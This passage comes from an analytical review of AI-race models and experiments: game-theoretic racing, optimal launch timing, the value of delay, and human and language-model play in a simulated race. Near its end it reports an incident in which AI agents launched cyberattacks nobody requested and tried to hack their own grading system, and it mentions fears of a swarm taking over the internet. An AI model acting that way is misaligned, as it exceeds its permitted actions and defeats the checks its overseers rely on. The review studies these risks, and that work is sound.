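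- Between about 2.3 years and seven months, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Below seven months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, though even two rational firms aren't certain to stop.

In the middle case, each firm waits for the other because somewhat faster news reduces what it loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. With slow news, a firm would lose so much by waiting that it might as well stop on the agreed date. With very fast news, stopping first becomes attractive because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low.

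### Why the two findings on information disagree

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers show less restraint when capabilities are hidden. Both results follow from their assumptions, and they conflict because the models differ in three ways.

The most important factor is whether a firm can respond to what the other does. Suppose that at λ = 0.1 the two level firms had to fix their speeds at the start and keep them forever. If the other firm paced, racing would be worth 10 years of current profit and pacing 6.7. If the other firm raced, racing would be worth 5 and pacing 2.9. Each firm would therefore race whatever the other did, and watching the other would change nothing. Information helps in the continuous model because a firm that sees the other stop pacing can respond, so the other gains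 nothing by doing so.

The models also differ in what developers can learn about their rivals. In the 2013 model, chance determines each team's capability, so a team may learn the bad news that a rival is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden progress, the firms know they start level, so they can't get that news. The only thing worth hiding is that one of them has started to race.

The 2013 race ends with a single winner, who has no reason to fear what the loser does next. In the continuous model, a firm that cheats faces its rival's reaction for as long as both survive.

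Armstrong and colleagues recognised part of this in a footnote, warning that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. If developers already know roughly how close their rivals are, most of the harm from that knowledge has already been done, so further openness about whether someone is secretly speeding up should mostly help, provided that the information arrives quickly and developers have time to respond. An evaluator could report only whether a developer has kept to an agreed pace, which would expose a breach without revealing exactly how capable each model is.

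### When waiting teaches the players about the risk

In both of these continuous models, everyone knows how dangerous each step is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that get better at handling a technology while they wait. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each period. In each period, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to the most powerful one it knows how to build. If it deploys a less powerful version, it understands that version better and runs less risk of a disaster. At level 3, deployment is perfectly safe and sure to work.

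A disaster costs both states 1, losing costs e (the enmity between them), and winning costs nothing. Suppose both are at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose e/2. If one deploys a weaker version now, let p be the chance that this ends the race, by victory or disaster, and δ the chance of disaster alone. Its gain from deploying is

p × e/2 − δ

With e = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the state would wait only if the risk of disaster were at least 12.5 percent. A rival can therefore lead a state to take a substantial risk even though waiting would make the technology completely safe.

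A wider gap between the leader and the laggard can raise or lower the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current AI, the laggard holds back until it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as the claim implies. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys its AI despite the risk. In one example, deploying its best version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version at a risk of 1 percent, so a tie is safer than a gap. Stafford and colleagues add that the leader may also take more risk then, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

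A large lead therefore doesn't make the world safe if the leader waits and a desperate rival goes ahead with a system it barely understands. Reducing enmity is more reliable, since in this model it never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium.

Partial progress on safety can make disaster more likely. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. Above 17 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make each deployment safer, but it could raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because the states would deploy more recklessly.

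Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs similarly imply that safety work can encourage or discourage racing, depending on what it improves. If a new safeguard lowers the hazard above the threshold from 0.06 to 0.04, firms that could have paced safely will race. Research that makes the threshold rise faster, which lets developers advance further without danger, has the opposite effect.

### Safety research, extra rivals and the finish

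Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers' choices don't affect the speed of safety progress, so a pause helps equally whether or not the leader's staff spend it on safety. If a pausing leader moves researchers and computing power into safety, the threshold rises faster and pausing is worth more. But if safety researchers need to study stronger models, a long pause may slow them down. The sharp threshold is also a simplification. In Gan's calibrated model, safety knowledge reduces the danger gradually and never removes it.

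Real developers also disagree about how large the hazard is. With the invented values, a developer who estimates it at 0.04 will race, while one who estimates it at 0.1 might pace if its rival did. The first developer's optimism could therefore lead both to race, even if the second developer's estimate is right.

With more than two firms, one that refuses to slow down can set the level of danger for everyone once it takes the lead. The effect of adding rivals varies, though. In a three-state version of their model, Stafford and colleagues find that having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is fairly low, while a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards' technology works well.

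The continuous model has no finish line, which is its most serious limitation for a claim about the last steps before AGI. Firms in the model can restrain each other because a firm that cheats stands to lose future profits. Suppose a developer starts racing in secret six months before AGI, its rival needs eight months to find out, and AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage. The rival then discovers the breach only after it has lost, so its threat to race in return is no deterrent. The final months may therefore resemble the 2013 model, while the years before them resemble Fudenberg and Koh's. If so, developers would have to agree to restraint and set up ways to check it well before AGI.

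In the middle region, theory can't determine whether firms will race or pace. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that suggest some leading developers think they are in this region. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

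Even firms that can coordinate may not choose the safest course. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's own progress is profitable enough, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing along the threshold, but they accept some risk of disaster. An arrangement that benefits both firms could therefore expose everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

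## How much delay is worth, and how much of it competition removes

Even a developer without rivals would have to decide when to stop waiting, because a longer safety margin also delays the cures AGI might bring. The time such a developer ought to wait is a baseline for measuring how much time competition removes.

### A developer with no rivals

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the best launch date for a decision-maker who fully controls it and cares only about people alive today. He calls this focus on living people the person-affecting perspective, and leaves the impersonal one, which also counts future generations, for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that goes well could prevent most such deaths. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the patient can wait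 for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime.

The average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom treats as a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If the launch fails, everyone dies, but if it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of failure was below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

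A decision-maker who can choose the date should often wait, because safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best waiting time in years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful one, and r is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the fraction is about 5.37. Multiplying the fraction by p gives 2.68, which has a natural logarithm of 0.99, and dividing that by r gives 9.4 years.

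The formula also implies that a developer should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the starting risk. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, that level is 18.6 percent. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year who could otherwise have expected to benefit. Below that level, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevents.

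Some of Bostrom's results for the best wait are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. Bostrom also adds a 3 percent discount rate, a doubling of the quality of life after AGI and some aversion to risk. Together these shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 8.4, with a risk of about 21 percent at launch.

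### Moving fast, then pausing

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for another year, 10 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

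In Bostrom's model, if an immediate launch would carry a 50 percent risk, the risk falls to about 30 percent by the time AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which halves the risk to about 15 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months. The model's assumptions partly determine these lengths, because Bostrom assumes that learning slows down at exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years.

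If the developer can also speed up the years before AGI, it often should do so and then pause before launching. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 20 percent, the developer would do best to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. With a starting risk of 80 percent, it shouldn't hurry, and should pause for three years after AGI arrives.

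The best length for a pause also depends on what the developer learns from tests. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI is available from the start, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

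A close rival can take away a leader's ability to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its lead for precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government-imposed pauses, which could come too early, push the work into secret military projects or never end. But he concedes that strong competition leaves little room for a leader to pause alone. A leader who is two weeks ahead can't take even the 3.6-month pause without losing its lead, so a close race can be too fast even for someone who considers only people alive today and wants to save them quickly.

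### Counting future generations

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out if they had.

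Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view one part of a more plausible mixed view, not the whole of ethics. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future ones. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive dies happy. This seems right, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the numbers a great deal.

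The best wait is much longer if only humanity's long-run survival matters. If the AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch is then just under 1 percent instead of 18.6 percent. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective. His 2026 results are therefore better read as the shortest waits that a reasonable view would support, given his assumptions about risk and safety progress.

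### Adding competitors

Gan models several developers competing during the takeoff period. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. At full speed, a developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. Each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period.

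More research raises capability faster, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed. Stronger models also help with the research, making it ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start. Safety knowledge builds up steadily, and each year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. A slower developer therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but is exposed to state risk for longer.

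With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, depends on the research share x (in percent) as follows:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

At 50 percent the right side is 2.83, which gives a T of 18 months. At 25 percent the square root is 1.41, the right side is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays the end by only about four months, partly because of the square root and partly because computing power keeps growing, so a slower developer has more of it at each later stage. To stretch the period to 69 months, a developer would have to cut capability research to just 0.06 percent of its computing power.

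### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period. When all developers race at 50 percent, an extra month removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge and adds about 2.6 through longer exposure, for a net reduction of 8.3 points after rounding. Because cumulative hazard is not a probability, the chance of catastrophe would fall by less, from 75 percent to about 73.

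A developer accepts another month only if its value exceeds what the developer loses by waiting. Gan calls this the hurdle. For developers that are level with each other, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, here three, and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, here one half, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if no one has a lead.

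The hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent, and it has three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25. Later profits are worth less, with or without rivals.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.5. This is the part of the danger added by one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe would ruin all three developers, but each weighs only its own loss, a third of the total.
- The contest contributes 7.5. A month's head start takes some of the chance of winning away from rivals.

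A common rule sets the same limit on development speed for every frontier developer. If the three developers chose it to maximize their joint profits, they would count the losses to all three. They would also ignore which of them wins, since one of them gets the prize at any common speed. Their only remaining reason to hurry would be discounting, so they would accept another month of delay as long as its value was above 0.25 percent.

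That figure leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, as well as the people who die waiting for cures. Adding Bostrom's 2.5 percent yearly death rate would raise the hurdle only to about 0.46 percent a month, and the best takeoff period would still be 55 to 69 months. If the risk starts at 75 percent and falls by Gan's 64 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years. With these inputs, the benefit of haste to people alive today doesn't justify the speed of the race.

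### What competition takes away

Gan compares the race with what developers would do if one or both of the forces behind it disappeared:

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality, contest remains | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
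| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In this example, competition removes 51 months of delay, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If every developer also had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance under the common rule would be 4.1 percent. Without a limit on speed, the same requirement would leave the chance of catastrophe at 53.6 percent, partly because developers would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent.

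The contest's share of the 69-point gap depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

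Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, which averages to 44 percent. So when the danger is smaller, indifference to other people's losses matters somewhat more than the desire to win.

One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one from the common rule. When one of three evenly matched developers slows down only slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of the industry's value, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so they do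 neither.

The number of developers strongly affects both time and risk. Two developers would take nearly 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, while four or five would race as fast as they could, finish in under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. For these figures, Gan assumes that more developers add danger only if they also go faster. If each additional developer brings its own danger, the research share can fall as developers are added, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one developer to five.

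Publishing everything would have the same effect as the common rule. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would end. Research by any developer would also advance everyone's system equally, so each developer would bear the full danger it added in proportion to what it gained. Gan stresses that this is an ideal. Real publication comes with delays, companies keep some results private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to choose its speed.

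Gan's developers are identical and choose their speeds at the same time, so none of these results shows what happens when a rival gets closer. The nearest substitute is κ, the reward for a head start. If κ were half as large, the three developers would take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. The model therefore supports the claim that competition shrinks the safety margin, but it doesn't test whether a four-month lead is safer than a two-week one. Gan notes that visible leads could change the outcome.

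### Where the numbers come from

The first row of the table, including the 18-month race, is an assumption rather than a prediction of the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan then chose κ so that the racing developers would put 50 percent of their computing power into research. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and what would change without the contest.

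Gan derives the rate of safety learning less directly. In the same example, the AI Futures Project judged that a safety-case regime could reduce the risk to around 40 percent. Under such a regime, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, in this example at an average of roughly 1 percent a month. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and calculates how fast researchers would have to learn for that pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project never equated the regime with a pause, so the estimate of what a month is worth depends on one group's guess about a different policy.

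Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of the race, but the common rule adds little time there. With the research share at 0.06 percent, the capability gains of those three months take a little under five months. The rule adds 51 months in total, and all but about two of them come earlier, when AI systems are weaker.

They still help in the model because Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work at any level of capability. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both expect researchers to learn more from stronger systems. The AI Futures Project therefore criticizes limits that fix the share of computing power for research, because most of the resulting delay comes at relatively low capability levels. If it is right, a rule that caused the same total delay but put more of it at the end could be safer than Gan's common rule.

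The fit to a 50 percent research share fails in several cases:

- When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium. The same danger is then squeezed into fewer months, so a developer that slows down spends longer exposed to a higher hazard. If κ keeps its original value, the developers race at the maximum share.
- When the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past 50 percent, even without a contest.
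- When the 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49 percent, or when more than about 79 percent of the hazard is state risk, delay is worth too little for the fit to work.

These cases are plausible. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff periods of 9 to 18 months, so 18 months is at the slow end. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5 and 10 percent, although the surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed. At these levels, a developer might hurry even if coming first brought no advantage.

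Without any safety learning, even a common rule would not slow developers down. Faster learning lowers the risk, but developers respond by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit. With learning 25 percent faster, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they speed up.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November 2026 he added that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small, and rejected a general pause. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and doesn't expect help from AI systems to shorten that to a year or two.

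They disagree less about the first year than this suggests. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated in August that American developers could pause for about a year before Chinese ones caught up, and that a year used wisely would reduce the risk substantially. They disagree mainly about how much risk would remain afterwards and whether anyone should accept it.

How much a delay is worth depends largely on the rate of safety progress. The table below starts from a 75 percent risk and applies several rates directly to that probability, as Bostrom does. It ignores any danger during the delay. The 64 percent rate is Gan's.

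| Yearly fall in risk | After 2 weeks | After 4 months | After 2 years | Time until risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 60.8% | 41 years |
| 50% | 72.9% | 59.5% | 18.8% | 6.2 years |
| 64% | 71.8% | 53.1% | 9.5% | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 68.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 1.9 years |

At 50 or 64 percent a year, both sides are right, because two years reduce the risk greatly but making it very small takes several more. Two years would be enough to make it very small only at about 90 percent. At 10 percent, even Amodei's more modest claim looks doubtful.

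Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Amodei proposes other measures as well, but this one alone wouldn't provide the year or two.

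There is little evidence that extra time makes AI safer. Amodei's main argument is that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. One example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their performance. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

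Researchers can study such incidents as real failures, and the incidents show that the methods developers were using in 2026 didn't reliably prevent this behaviour. But they don't show how long a remedy takes, or whether one that works on today's models would work on much stronger ones. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, even fast safety research might come too late at the present pace of AI development.

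How much damage a close rival does depends on this rate, which is uncertain. Suppose a leader would spend its whole lead on safety, and a rival cuts that lead from four months to two weeks. At Gan's rate of learning, the risk rises from about 53 to 72 percent. At 10 percent a year, it rises only from about 72 to 75 percent, because the leader could have achieved little in four months.

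## Experiments and exercises that put people in a simulated race

The models so far make assumptions about how developers respond to a rival. In Gan's model, for instance, each developer picks the research share that serves it best given what the others pick. Researchers can check such assumptions by having people run a simulated race. The main experiment of this kind derives from a game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

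### The game behind the experiments

Two developers race over many rounds, each choosing Safe or Unsafe in every round. A Safe move has a cost and advances the developer one step. An Unsafe move is free and advances the developer s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers split a small income in every round, with more going to the faster one, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

A developer that plays Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance is p if it plays Unsafe in every round, and it falls in proportion to the share of rounds it plays Safe. If p is 60 percent, a developer that plays Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of a setback.

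Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who each follow one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or conditionally safe (Safe in the first round, then whatever the rival did in the previous round). Players tend to copy others who earn more, so successful strategies spread without any player calculating its best choice.

Suppose that the prize B is close and worth far more than the income along the way, and that a Safe developer needs W rounds to finish. Two Safe developers share the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. Two Unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p) × s × B/2W. Both are better off playing Safe when

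p > 1 − 1/s

But an Unsafe developer that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. It earns (1 − p) × s × B/W per round, and the Safe one earns almost nothing. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, Safe players earn more on average only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, Unsafe play benefits both developers and spreads. Above 78 percent, the danger is great enough for Safe play to spread without any rules. In between, both developers would be better off playing Safe, but Unsafe play takes over. Adding developers widens this middle range and eliminates the range above it, because a larger group is more likely to include one who always plays Unsafe and therefore wins.

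When the prize is far away, the income from each round matters more. At a risk of 60 percent, Unsafe players dominate short races, while Safe and conditionally safe players dominate long ones. This fits the claim's emphasis on the last steps before AGI, although Han and colleagues compare whole races of different lengths, not the early and late stages of one race.

### People playing for a few pounds

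In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online. Each participant ran an imaginary company, which advanced one step with a Safe move and 1.5 steps with an Unsafe move. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both played Safe and 2 units if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

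From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps then won 100 units, or both received 50 if they tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. Each player could see the other's past moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

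The rules imply the following average earnings for players who never change their move:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a pair does far better by staying Safe, but each player is tempted to play Unsafe once. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, because the smallest lead decides the race, as in the 2013 model. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings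 from 59 units to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round on, people played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent.

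After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which played Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. In a simple comparison, this group played Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but the difference was not significant after controlling for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also played at different times, and about 69 percent of the people in this group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The lower risk may therefore not explain why people were less careful.

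### How players responded to a rival and to a lead

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. They call this part of the analysis exploratory because they hadn't planned it in advance. Patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance.

The most robust predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's last move. In their fullest statistical model, its coefficient is 0.607, so the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of playing Unsafe would then do so about 65 percent of the time. (These figures apply to a player whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average.)

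The effect of being ahead is more complicated. If both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296). But if the leader's own last move was Unsafe, a second coefficient of +0.466 more than cancels the first. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives four cases:

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe, per step of lead |
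|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

So a leader who has already started playing Safe tends to continue, especially with a larger lead, but a leader who has just played Unsafe shows no sign of becoming more careful. The two increases could well be chance, since the sum of significant coefficients isn't necessarily significant. But they are enough to rule out a simple reading of the title, in which people who are ahead become careful and people who are behind become reckless. In a simpler analysis that averages over all four cases, a lead has no significant effect.

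Even the −26 percent is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that model, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, and both it and the coefficient for the lead narrowly miss significance. People probably do react to a rival who cuts corners, but how strongly is uncertain.

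A bigger problem for testing whether close rivals shrink the leader's safety margin is that players can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rivals. Everyone starts level, and a one-step lead means exactly two more Unsafe moves. Nobody leads because of better engineers or more computing power, so the leaders are the players who have taken more risks, and winners played Unsafe more often than losers. The experiment therefore can't test the 2013 model's prediction that a larger lead means more safety. Giving one player a head start of random length would test it, and wouldn't cost much more.

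Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the Unsafe play that pressure caused. Every participant had a rival, and the pressure was the same in every group.

### What the rules leave out

In this experiment, a setback hit only a winner or a tied player, and a loser kept all the income from the individual rounds. In a race to AGI, losing doesn't protect anyone from the winner's mistakes. When the maximum risk in the experiment is 90 percent, a player who starts Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe, and then matches the rival's moves, loses narrowly and earns 16.6 units on average. A player who plays Unsafe from the start ties and earns only 6.8. Losing narrowly is therefore better than tying in the experiment, but it wouldn't be in a race where the winner's catastrophe also kills the loser.

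In the models discussed earlier, shared danger can make developers either more careful or less. In Han and colleagues' simulations, sharing the damage between the racers didn't change the results when the prize was close. It is not yet known whether the same is true of people.

The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, and the 100-unit prize was worth another £2, with total bonuses capped at £5. Someone may enjoy taking a 50 percent chance of losing £2. An executive who fears human extinction might take far fewer risks, and one who expects a decisive advantage over every competitor might take more.

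The players were also members of the public rather than developers. They were recruited through the research platform Prolific, and each decided alone within two minutes. They couldn't talk to their rival, sign an agreement or pause to study a problem. They had no safety team to object and no investors to satisfy, and they knew the exact risk of every move. Because the race ended at random, they also couldn't tell when the finish was near, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people become less careful in the last steps.

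### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Humans played Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the same rounds.

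For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the rate over whole races at each level of risk. The human figures here start from the second round:

| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
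| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

The Gemini models played Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano's play hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is close to the strategy that earns a pair the most. An evolutionary model of the game, run at its main settings, predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent risk and almost none at 90 percent, which is very different from how people played.

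Players with similar averages can also behave quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did overall, but its rival's moves barely helped predict its own. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on each group's decisions and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of that reliance for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, at 51 percent, although it played Unsafe much less often. People also varied far more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical sequences of moves, people produced all eleven, while the two Claude models produced almost only two.

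They also ran 180 races among three to five players, with only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2 percent of the time with three players, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83.7 and 87.0 percent. These results don't refute Han and colleagues' prediction that a larger field encourages Unsafe play, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

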